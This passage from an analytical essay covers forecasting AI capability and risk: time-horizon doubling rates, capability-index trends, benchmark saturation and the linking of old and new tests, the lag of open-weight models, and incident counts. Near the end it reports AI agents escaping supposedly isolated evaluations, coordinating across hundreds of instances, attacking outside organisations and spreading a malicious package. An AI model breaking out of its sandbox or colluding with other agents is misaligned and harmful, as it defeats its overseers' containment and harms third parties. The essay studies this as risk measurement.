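For a given period and set of tasks, the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. When METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Over two years of growth, a 20% cut in the final value would lengthen an 89-day doubling time only to about 93 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference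 between people, could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

An error like that hardly affects the slope of the trend, but it changes the estimated dates of Vaintrob's milestones. If a threat becomes feasible at a horizon of 12 hours and horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves the date by about five months in either direction. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. The public data can't rule this out, and it could make the doubling time itself wrong.

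The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more evenly, by about 14 to 15 points a year. iXBT reports a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. At the earlier ratio of five points to one doubling, 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months. The table shows a hypothetical frontier that moves at that pace from a one-hour horizon. The last column is for a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1.

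| | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 140 | 1 hour | 50% |
| After one year | 154 | 7 hours | 80% |
| After two years | 168 | 48 hours | 94% |

Progress is steady when measured by the index, accelerating sharply when measured in hours, and appears to be slowing when measured by the benchmark. Anyone who claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down therefore has to say which scale they are using.

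One company can also speed up while the overall frontier advances steadily. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

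Some of the models behind that finding are unreleased, so outsiders can't test the most capable models. METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside Anthropic, but outsiders can't fully check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Results from real work put the level much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, horizons on real work would grow at the same rate as on the benchmarks but trail them by about five doublings, or 20 months if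 horizons double every four months. The article argues that the gap is growing, in which case the delay is growing too.

But the real work that agents are given may also be changing. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours, from 23% to 46%. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they delegate harder ones, the figures understate progress.

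Models with openly available weights need a separate curve, because anyone can run them without safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the frontier by about four months, which is roughly five points on the index or one doubling of the horizon. Suppose that, without safeguards, the best closed model would add $100 million of harm a year and the best open model $60 million. If safeguards prevent 90% of the closed model's harm, it adds $10 million, so the open model is more dangerous even though it is less capable.

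Fast progress also makes test results go out of date sooner. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a warning sign helps only if it appears well before the dangerous ability and developers run tests in between. With horizons doubling every four months, a developer that tests once a year could find an eightfold increase from one test to the next. Frequent testing doesn't help if the warning sign and the dangerous ability appear together, for example because one training improvement produced both.

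### When a test runs out

A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. On a 200-task benchmark with the same slope of 0.1, sampling error leaves a range about six index points wide for a model that scores 50% and about 22 points wide for one that scores 97%. At the recent pace, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress.

In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and it now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release with five tasks over ten working days, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a dataset of conceptual arguments. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.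 Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

To continue a trend after a test becomes too easy, researchers have to link it to its replacement. The usual way is to give both tests to the same models while the old one is still hard enough and the new one isn't too hard. In an invented example, one model scores 50% on the old test and 10% on the new one, and another scores 80% and 31%. Measured in log-odds, the new test is harder by 2.2 for both models. A later model scores 90% on the new test, which is 2.2 in log-odds. Adding the 2.2 difference in difficulty puts it at 4.4 on the old test's scale, equivalent to a score of 98.8%. On the old test, that score would have been barely distinguishable from 98% or 99%.

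The conversion works only if the difference in difficulty is about the same for every model. If the new test were harder by 1 for one model and by 4 for another, the tests would measure different skills, and researchers should start a new trend. That could happen when open-ended tasks replace ones that a program can check. METR compared its old and new tasks on mostly the same models, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 still changed by about a fifth.

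If the bar for coverage is "solves 80% of the test", making the test harder lowers coverage even though no model has become weaker. Irregular's approach avoids this if the bar is a fixed level of difficulty and testers add harder levels above it.

### Checking the curve against incidents

Records of actual harm don't saturate, and they can show whether a risk curve is right. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

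The models needed considerable skill to do this, but with working barriers between the tests and the internet, they would have harmed nobody outside. A risk curve that holds access and safeguards fixed can't predict such events unless it includes the chance that a barrier fails.

Researchers could test a curve by publishing the number of incidents it predicts for the next year at a given level of capability, then counting the incidents that occur. The test is weak when the numbers are small. Suppose a straight line predicts six serious incidents and a steeper curve predicts 12. If incidents are independent, a count of nine would be consistent with both predictions, since nine or more would happen about 15% of the time under the first and nine or fewer about 24% of the time under the second. If the predictions were 60 and 120, a count of 90 would be strong evidence against both.

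Incident counts also have to be adjusted for how much people use AI. iXBT reports that the work done by OpenAI's agents rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. If incidents had doubled over the same period with the same number of researchers, the rate per agent workday would have fallen by more than 80%. Total harm would still have risen, so a forecast needs both the rate and the total.

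Disclosure adds more noise, because companies often find incidents late and choose what to publish. Incidents also come in clusters, since one faulty set-up can lead to several break-ins that together provide little more evidence than a single one. Companies could collect larger samples by counting near misses, such as agents' attempts to reach blocked systems, per thousand workdays of agent use. Those records would help test predictions about common failures, but a rare catastrophe might have no near misses of the same kind.
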